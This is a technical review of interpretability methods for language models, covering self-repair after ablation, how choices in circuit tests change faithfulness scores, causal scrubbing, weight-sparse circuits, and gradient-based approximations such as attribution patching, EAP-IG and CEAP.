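The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Growth correlated positively with the repair each head actually carried out in eleven of twelve tests on GPT-2 small, which covered four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads, then ablated ten more heads chosen by each method. Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random heads in every model. But averaged across model families, it did 6.7 times the random damage, compared with 6.9 times for a gradient-based method that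 uses only the intact model.

### Does the ablation create the repair?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but changed their view because the rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. They warned that other apparent repair might also be a by-product of pushing the model off-distribution. Later work suggests that much of the response is built into the intact model, although the ablation determines how much of it appears.

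In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against that of the previous layer. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 (0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite). The pattern emerged during pretraining. When they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed that output, the next layer sometimes added content in the missing direction. This looks like the suppressor case, but the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in IOI.

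*Every Ablation Is a Dose* claims more generally that self-repair is a fixed coupling between components. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference between "true" and "false" when judging a statement. They varied the dose of this signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer). They then fitted each later component's contribution to that judgment with a straight line, own + γλ.

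If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. With own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the normal run, 1 at half the signal and 2 with none. A component can therefore appear inactive in the intact model and still follow the line, without a separate mechanism that turns it on during ablation. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at ½ and −½ fairly well. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so these counts don't measure how common such couplings are in general.

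GPT-2 small gives similar results. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the researchers could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. When Gong and colleagues weakened the Name Movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backup heads' output also rose gradually, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. If the backup heads were reacting to an extreme internal state, their output would more likely have risen only near full removal.

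Rescaling, by contrast, depends heavily on the intervention. It explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true-or-false experiments, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% would suggest. Those experiments moved a neuron's value towards its value on a matched statement, which needn't reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

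## How do the choices made in a circuit test change its score?

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once. The score reflects the spoofing and self-repair from all these ablations, as well as the researcher's choices about how to run the test. Miller and colleagues list six such choices.

| Choice | Common options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, SAE features | How small a part the circuit can leave out |
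| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | How many later components receive the replacement |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Which information survives |
| Token positions | Every position, or the positions that the circuit specifies | Whether a head can belong to the circuit at one word and not at another |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Whether the score should fall or recover |
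| Set | The circuit or its complement | Which part of the model has to do without its normal values |

The last two choices combine into four tests. If the circuit is right, then:

- ablating the circuit in a normal run destroys the behaviour;
- ablating the complement in a normal run preserves it;
- restoring the circuit in a corrupted run brings it back;
- restoring the complement in a corrupted run doesn't.

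The second and third tests both check whether the circuit reproduces the full model's answer, but they differ in strictness. When a researcher restores a head's normal output in a corrupted run, that output reaches every later component, including those outside the circuit, which can use it to help produce the answer. An incomplete circuit may therefore still pass. Ablating every edge outside the circuit in a normal run blocks the paths through those outside components.

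### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues described their IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating nodes. They replaced the activations of nodes outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, using about seven examples of each sentence template. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

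Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically clear for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of following the circuit's own positions, lowered the score consistently.
- The score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts to get the replacement value.
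- Prompts where the repeated name came first scored higher than prompts where it came second.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit alone scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The most troubling result came from ablating edges at the positions the circuit specifies, which is the test closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Its median score was well over 100%.

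Scores like these would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in their circuit, and might have led them to include different edges. The problem also occurs outside IOI. For the circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation, edge ablation gave a much better score with means than with resampled values. The researchers who found that circuit had resampled whole nodes. Ablating edges instead might have made them trust it less if they used resampled values, or more if they used means.

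### Averaging before or after taking the percentage

Even with all six choices fixed, there are two ways to turn the same measurements into a percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Another way is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Two invented prompts show how much the results can differ.

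| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%, which suggests that the circuit is slightly too weak. Averaging the percentages instead gives 137.5%, which suggests that it is much too strong.

Dividing the averages in effect weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference on that prompt, so prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. Averaging the percentages counts both equally, so prompts where the full model barely prefers either name can strongly affect the score. If the full model's logit difference on prompt 2 were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the circuit's percentage there would be 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found real prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and averaging the percentages gave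 the IOI circuit a substantially higher score.

Dividing the averages seems the better default because one prompt with a denominator near zero can't dominate the result, but this method can also hide large errors in both directions.

### A transformer with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so the retest can't show which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position, the program they examined outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the right outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

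The compiled model has two layers with one head each, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. That head receives one edge from the MLP and one directly from the input, and it uses the input edge only for token positions. Information about which tokens are x must therefore come through the MLP.

Suppose a researcher resamples the edge from the input, taking its values from the sequence z, w, w, y, x. The letters are different but the positions are the same, so the head receives the same positional information and the output doesn't change. The edge therefore doesn't count as part of the circuit under resampling. Zero ablation also removes the positional information, which makes the output wrong, so under that method the edge is part of the circuit.

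This had already caused confusion. The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC, the method that removes edges one by one, compared three search methods on this model. All three used resampling or an approximation to it, but the paper scored them against the circuit needed under zero ablation, so they all appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit needed under resampling, which all three recovered perfectly. A benchmark can therefore penalise a search method for using a different ablation from the one used to define the correct circuit.

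Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". This seems right for the choice of replacement value. The circuit needs the edge that carries positions if the researcher is asking how the model calculates a proportion from scratch, but not if they take the positions as given. Which circuit is more correct therefore depends on the question the researcher wants it to answer.

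The conclusion explains less of the disagreement over IOI. Averages over seven prompts and over a hundred estimate the same quantity, but the smaller sample estimates it less accurately. The choice between nodes and edges isn't arbitrary either. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified as edges needs an edge-level test, and that one specified with token positions needs a test that distinguishes between those positions. By that standard, the original IOI test didn't match the hypothesis it was meant to test.

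If an edge matters only under zero ablation, it may carry constant information, as in the compiled model, or it may just look important because zero is off-distribution. A trained model has no source program that we could check to find out which is true.

### Do conclusions survive a different ablation?

In two studies from 2026, researchers changed the ablation to check their own results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* asked whether a language model uses different circuits for common and rare words. The model had to copy the word that had followed the same five words earlier in the prompt. The researchers drew these words from four frequency bands and a frequency-weighted mixture. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

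The circuits from different bands contained somewhat different edges. To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges shared by all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four. For example, if the edges found only for rare words did something special for those words, they should have helped more with rare words than with common ones. The table gives the rise in accuracy as a fraction, first on the edges' own condition and then on the others.

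| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.122 / 0.099 | −0.115 / −0.127 | 0.115 / 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.127 / 0.127 | 0.401 / 0.386 |
| 410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.001 / 0.002 | 0.361 / 0.293 |
| 1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.427 / 0.358 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.004 / 0.003 | 0.141 / 0.093 |

Under resampling, the edges helped slightly more on their own condition in every model, and the difference was statistically significant. Under zero ablation, the difference was at most 0.012 and changed sign in two models. Under mean ablation, it wasn't significant in any model. The researchers concluded that resampling probably caused the small advantage.

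The table is weaker evidence than it first appears that the advantage disappears under zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, so the added edges hardly helped on any condition and no advantage could have shown. Only the 160M model gives a useful comparison under zero ablation, and there the advantage did disappear. With mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger than with resampling (0.048–0.069 compared with 0.016–0.028), so its failure to reach significance is weak evidence that it disappeared. The main finding is much better supported, because under both resampling and mean ablation, edges from one band gave most of their benefit to the other bands too.

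The same study found that the choice between nodes and edges had a much larger effect. When the researchers kept only the core edges, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one core edge, as a node-level test does, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model, it rose by 85 percentage points.

In IOI, by contrast, the edge-level test gave the higher scores, so a more detailed test doesn't always give lower ones. This may be because the tasks use different measures. The IOI score is a logit difference, which can rise above the full model's when a test cuts connections that work against the right answer. Copying accuracy can't exceed 100%, and these models were already close to that, so cutting more connections could do little but lower it.

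*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found conclusions that hardly depended on the replacement value. It covered six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers ranked the model's parts on 1,000 prompts and kept those that came in the top 10% on at least half of them. They then ablated this circuit and measured two things on new prompts:

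- Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy. If the model normally scores 80%, and the two ablations leave 70% and 30%, necessity is 40/80, or 0.5.
- The specificity gap is the fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

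| Parts in the circuit | Necessity, zero / mean | Specificity gap, zero / mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 points |
| Neurons | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks mattered for their tasks but weren't specific to them, since ablating the circuit for another task did about as much damage. Circuits of neurons were far more specific. Both conclusions held under zero and mean ablation, and for heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

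These measures probably held up because each one compares two ablations of the same kind by subtracting one result from the other. If zeroing any 20 components lowers the model's score by ten points through general disruption, the subtraction cancels that drop. A faithfulness score has no such control. The study didn't repeat its tests with resampling, though, and its mean activations came from altered prompts for the same task, so they kept whatever those prompts had in common.

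Other choices mattered much more. Switching from heads and MLP blocks to neurons changed the specificity gap from almost nothing to about 30 points. Ranking heads and MLP blocks with a different gradient-based method reduced necessity under zero ablation from 0.56 to 0.11.

### Causal scrubbing

Changing the settings shows whether a score is stable, but a wrong circuit could still score well under several of them. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It tests the whole explanation of a circuit, including the role that the explanation gives to each part. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes its two conditions:

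1. If the explanation treats two values of a component as meaning the same thing, they must be interchangeable. Suppose a head supposedly detects only whether a number is even. Replacing its output for 4 with its output for 18 shouldn't change the answer.
2. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, the model must still work when that component takes any value from its normal range.

Mean ablation checks only a weak version of the second condition because it tries a single replacement value. Suppose two components output 3 and 7 on half of the prompts and 7 and 3 on the rest, so their total is always 10. The later layers give the right answer as long as the total is from 8 to 12. Replacing the first component's output with its average, 5, gives totals of 12 and 8, so the component looks irrelevant. Replacing it with its output on a random prompt gives a total of 10 half of the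 time, but the other half gives 14 or 6, and the model fails on those.

Scrubbing therefore detects a dependence that mean ablation misses. But a total of 14 never occurs in a normal run, so this failure is also an example of spoofing. The later layers can work without any information from the first component, as long as it doesn't contradict the second. A researcher who wants to know where the information comes from might reasonably prefer the result from mean ablation, while one who wants a complete account of the mechanism should prefer scrubbing.

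Scrubbing can also take a lot of computation. In its full form, it treats each path from input to output separately, so one head can receive different values along different paths. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and a path can go through or around each of them, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths even without dividing the attention blocks into heads. Miller and colleagues left out such tests because they are often intractable.

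### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers used mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections and its function was easier to work out. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

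The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one for every neuron and every channel that the model reads from or writes to. The training rewarded good performance on the task and penalised each part that stayed on. Switching a part off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

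One circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. When the researchers ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, performance collapsed.

They concede that the circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. For some tasks, they could reduce every activation in the circuit to just two values without losing much performance, which supports the claim that only the meaning of a value matters, but for other tasks they couldn't. In early experiments, requiring irrelevant parts to tolerate any normal value was a much harder test than mean ablation.

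They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unnatural average can matter only if the circuit depends on the part it replaces, and that it should then make the circuit's score too low far more often than too high. They add that activation patching disturbs the model even less but misses more of the parts a task needs. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each pair of matched prompts uses the same variable name, so patching from one prompt to the other leaves the name in place, and a circuit can pass without the part that copies it. Averaging over the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part to pass.

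This defence works better for a circuit chosen in advance than for one found by training. Most unnatural combinations of averages may well do harm, but training the switches on the task loss favours the exceptional combinations that help. The researchers also adjusted the scale and offset of the final logits after pruning, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. This adjustment can improve the score without changing the circuit, and they say it is unclear whether it is principled.

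### Evidence that such circuits can be wrong

In 2026, the forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reported a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, which looked interpretable, but four checks suggested that these circuits could misrepresent the model.

One experiment used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. The model is unlikely to have learned this in training, yet the pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer a probability of more than 95%. The sensible version, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

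In another circuit, a head that normally attends strongly to the name attended equally to every word. The circuit had left out the step by which the model finds the name, but it still worked because its remaining nodes responded only to names, so attending to the other words did no harm. Some nodes also changed function. For example, one responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

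The most direct evidence came from testing the circuits on new prompts. In a simplified form of IOI, the model completes "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The author pruned using only prompts with two people of different genders. A circuit can solve these by finding the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. On prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81%, so it must have been using the first person's gender. The author ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new prompts, so they were using the opposite of the second person's gender.

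A commenter objected to the argument from random search, saying that if you look through enough scrap metal, you will eventually find a piece that works as a screw, but that doesn't mean real screws have no purpose. This objection is fair for the nonsense task, which shows only that the method can find accidental circuits. The objection doesn't address the test with new prompts, where the circuits clearly did something different from the model.

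The results may not apply fully to OpenAI's circuits. The models were small, and the author replaced the removed parts with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their mean values. This surprised a commenter, whose own experiments had generally found the opposite. In hindsight, the author thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gentler tests tend to produce small, tidy circuits, but they may be tidy partly because they leave out things the model does.

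Layer normalisation may cause part of the problem, because its rescaling can let a few remaining nodes produce a confident answer that originally required many. Holding the normalisation at its value in the full model made circuits with the same loss much larger. These circuits generalised better to the new prompts in one model but worse in another.

### Ablating only part of the complement

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests only one of the many possible states of the rest of the model. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warned that a circuit search can therefore score well while removing important parts whose effects cancel. The commenter suggested instead ablating random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or using a second, adversarial optimisation to find the subset whose removal raises the loss most.

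A hypothetical model of the pronoun task shows how this works. Component A identifies the first person's gender. Component B outputs the opposite of the second person's gender, and component C cancels B's output. The table gives the logit difference in favour of the correct pronoun.

| Ablated | Different genders | Same gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| A and C, leaving B | 3 | −3 |
| A only | 0 | 0 |
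| B and C, leaving A | 3 | 3 |
| B only | 0 | 6 |

If the test prompts all contain people of different genders, B alone seems to be a perfect circuit. Ablating its whole complement, A and C, leaves the score at 3, but ablating only A leaves B and C, which cancel each other, so the score falls to 0. If A and C each have an even chance of being ablated, a random test ablates only A a quarter of the time. In a large model, the subset that exposes the problem may be far rarer. If it requires ablating ten particular components and keeping ten others, a random choice finds it about once in a million tries, whereas an adversary can search for it directly.

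But the test also rejects A, the component that actually gives the model its answer, because ablating B alone leaves C with nothing to cancel and the score is again 0. Only a circuit containing A, B and C passes every version of the test. The stricter test exposes the wrong circuit, but it also requires the circuit to include parts that have no net effect in normal runs. Prompts with two people of the same gender are a simpler way to separate A from B, if the researcher thinks to try them.

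An adversary can also defeat a good circuit by exploiting random noise. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each raise or lower the logit difference by 0.01, at random on each prompt. Ablating all of them changes the logit difference by only about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. But an adversary that can choose a new subset for every prompt will ablate only the 500 or so nodes that raise the logit difference, lowering it by about 5. That would be enough to reverse the answer in IOI, where the full model's average logit difference is 3.56.

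The commenter's solution is to make the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. With 100 prompts in the example, each node's random effects largely average out, and the adversary's maximum gain falls from 5 to about 0.4. Batch size then also affects the score. The commenter had used these methods for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, and the discussion includes no test of them on the weight-sparse circuits.

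## How much do results vary with the inputs, and what do fast approximations add?

Even if a researcher fixes every choice in a circuit test, the result depends on which prompts are in the dataset. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat an ablation effect as a statistical estimate. Each edge has an average effect over all the prompts that could represent the task, and a finite dataset only approximates that average.

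Exact measurements of edge effects in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half the mean, as noted earlier. On the same tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

Averaging over n prompts divides either figure by √n, which gives these standard errors as percentages of the mean:

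| Prompts | Exact ablation, if the standard deviation is half the mean | Attribution patching, if it equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 32% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.2% |

With these figures, attribution patching needs four times as many prompts as exact ablation for the same precision, but it still takes far less compute. By Méloux and colleagues' count, exact ablation takes two forward passes per edge and prompt, or about 65,000 passes per prompt for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt for all the edges. It would therefore be the better choice if sampling were the only source of error, but it also has systematic errors, which extra prompts don't remove.

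### Why small errors produce different circuits

Even a standard error of 5% can change which edges a circuit search includes, because the search keeps or drops each edge by comparing its estimated effect with a threshold. When an edge's true effect is close to the threshold, a small error in the estimate can make the search wrongly include or exclude it.

If a model has 10 edges far above the threshold and 20 almost exactly on it, a search will keep the 10 strong edges and, on average, half of the borderline ones, for a circuit of 20. A second search on new prompts will also find about 20, but the two circuits will share only 5 of the borderline edges. In total, 15 of the 25 edges found by either search are in both circuits, so the Jaccard index is 0.6, even though both searches measured every effect to within a few per cent. Using more prompts leaves fewer edges close enough to the threshold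 to be in doubt.

The bootstrap is a standard way to measure this instability without collecting more data:

1. Start with a dataset of n prompts and their matched counterfactual prompts.
2. Draw n pairs from it at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Run the whole circuit search on this new dataset: score the edges, average the scores and select a circuit.
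4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times.
5. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits), and report its mean and spread.

Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 resamples, using attribution patching with integrated gradients, a more accurate variant explained below. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (SVA), where the model must continue a sentence with a singular or plural verb. They also ran the search on new datasets for the same tasks, and on paraphrased prompts for two of the tasks. The table gives the average overlap between circuits.

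| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
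| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of 20 edges share about 14. The average also makes the method look slightly more consistent than it is, because the SVA circuit in GPT-2 small has only one edge, which every resample found. Without that circuit, the bootstrap average is 0.50.

The gap between the first two columns is puzzling. A bootstrap sample should change the averages about as much as a new dataset of the same size, since the standard error is the same. Méloux and colleagues conclude that sampling noise affects individual edges while the general mechanism is more robust. But in Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Resampling alone seems unlikely to cause that much disagreement, so the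 two experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the circuits. The low bootstrap figures are still good evidence of instability, but I wouldn't conclude much from the difference between the columns.

### Attribution patching

The approximation comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Let m(a) be the output measure when a component has activation a, and let a′ be its activation on the matched prompt. Counterfactual ablation measures m(a′) − m(a). If m were a straight line with the slope that it has at a, then

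m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

The right-hand side is the change in activation times the gradient. For a vector, this is the sum of each coordinate's change times its own gradient. For an edge, the change is in the first component's output, and the gradient is with respect to the second component's input.

The method is fast because one backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that, with a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position, each of which would need a separate run under exact ablation.

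Attribution patching uses a linear approximation, which can give an effect the wrong sign, as in the earlier numerical example. A component's output a is either 3 or 7, and the later layers compute |a − 4|. Changing a from 3 to 7 raises the result from 1 to 3, so the exact effect is +2. But the slope at 3 is −1, so attribution patching estimates 4 × (−1) = −4.

### Important components that the gradient misses

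Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with false negatives, components that matter but get a low score. False positives do less harm because a researcher can catch them by exactly ablating the components that attribution patching ranks highest, but this check misses important components that were ranked too low.

Saturation is one cause of false negatives. An attention head converts its scores for the earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1, and once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score barely change the weights. With only two tokens and a score difference of 6, the first gets a weight of 0.998, and the slope there is about 0.0025. If an ablation lowers the difference by 8, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02.

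To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly with the replacement values and use the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all the heads takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. Self-repair makes this likely because later components respond in the opposite direction. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, so the component looks ten times less important than it is.

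Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate each time, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten still gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12, to allow for the component's own layer, so the final estimate is 1.10/11 = 0.10. The estimate usually won't be exactly right, but it is much less likely to be close to zero by accident. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer.

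Kramár and colleagues call the version with both corrections AtP\*. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop recovered a few neurons that the basic method had missed badly. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt. They therefore recommend that, for datasets, researchers use only the attention correction for heads and the basic method for neurons.

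They also take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different prompts don't cancel. The drawback is that noise in the estimates doesn't cancel either. If a component's estimated effect is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average effect is 0, but its average absolute effect is 1, however many prompts the researcher uses.

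Both corrections can still miss important components. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top-ranked components and ablate random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking may have missed. This works as long as the effect of ablating several components together is roughly the sum of their individual effects.

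### Integrated gradients and conductance

A researcher can average the slope over several points between the two activations instead of using the slope at one point. This is attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG when applied to edges. In the example with |a − 4|, the slope is −1 from 3 to 4 and +1 from 4 to 7. Its average over the whole path is 0.5, so the estimated effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which matches the exact effect.

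Mueller and colleagues describe two versions. One moves the activations in equal steps, as in the example, but must do so separately for each layer. The other moves only the input embeddings in equal steps and lets the model compute everything else. With five steps, this second version takes about five times as long as basic attribution patching, whatever the number of layers.

The second version has a flaw. When the input moves in equal steps, an activation inside the model may hardly move in some steps and jump in others, but EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with a method called CEAP, which uses a quantity known as conductance. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) If gₖ is the gradient at step k, aₖ is the activation there, and K is the number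 of steps, the two scores are:

| Method | Score for one coordinate of an edge |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) × (a_K − a₀)/K |
| CEAP | g₀ × (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ × (a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1} × (a_K − a_{K−1}) |

EAP-IG multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's average change per step, while CEAP multiplies it by the activation's change in that step. If the activation changes by the same amount in every step, the two scores are the same.

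In a counterexample from Wu and colleagues, rescaled here to whole numbers, two edges contribute separately to the output, and the input changes in three steps. The first edge's activation changes by 1, then 3, then 1, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so the large middle change has no effect on the output. The second edge's activation changes by 1 at each step, with a gradient of 1 each time.

| Method | First edge | Second edge |
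|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 2 | 3 |
| Attribution patching | 5 | 3 |
| EAP-IG | 3.3 | 3 |
| CEAP | 2 | 3 |

A search that can keep only one edge should keep the second, but attribution patching and EAP-IG would both select the first. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when their contributions add up, as they do here. In a transformer, the contributions add up in the residual stream, but later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

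One test of whether CEAP gives more stable circuits used about 10,000 prompts for each of SVA, IOI and Greater-Than. Four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn, with no prompt repeated within a sample. A circuit was then searched for in each sample, and the overlap was computed for all six pairs of circuits. The test covered a range of circuit sizes in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and handled each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much.

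CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful, though. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods follow the path between two normal runs, whereas a circuit test ablates thousands of edges at once and takes the model off that path. They used 200 steps for both methods, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain at the five steps Mueller and colleagues used. Running 200 steps takes 40 times as much computation as running five.

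### Does better scoring find better circuits?

*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests these methods by the circuits they find. For each method, the researchers built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measured the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so zero is the best score. "Colour questions" are simple multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and "science questions" are the harder part of a set of school science questions.

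| Method and replacement value | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact ablation, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
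| EAP-IG on activations, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Surprisingly, exact ablation did worse on Qwen than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues think this may be because it was too slow to run on as many prompts. If so, this is an example of the trade-off described at the start of the section, where a precise measurement on a few prompts can be worse than a rough one on many. They also point out that exact ablation, like attribution patching, measures each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together.

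EAP-IG on inputs did best overall, but not in every test. It was much better than basic attribution patching for IOI in Qwen, but slightly worse on the science questions. In the small model with a known circuit, it identified the true edges with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for basic attribution patching and 0.81 for EAP-IG on activations. Exact ablation scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing.

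The choice of replacement value often mattered more than the choice of gradient method. With basic attribution patching, counterfactual values gave better circuits than mean values in all 11 combinations of task and model, but the test itself used counterfactual values, which favours this result. The practical lesson is to search for a circuit with the same replacement value that will later be used to test it.

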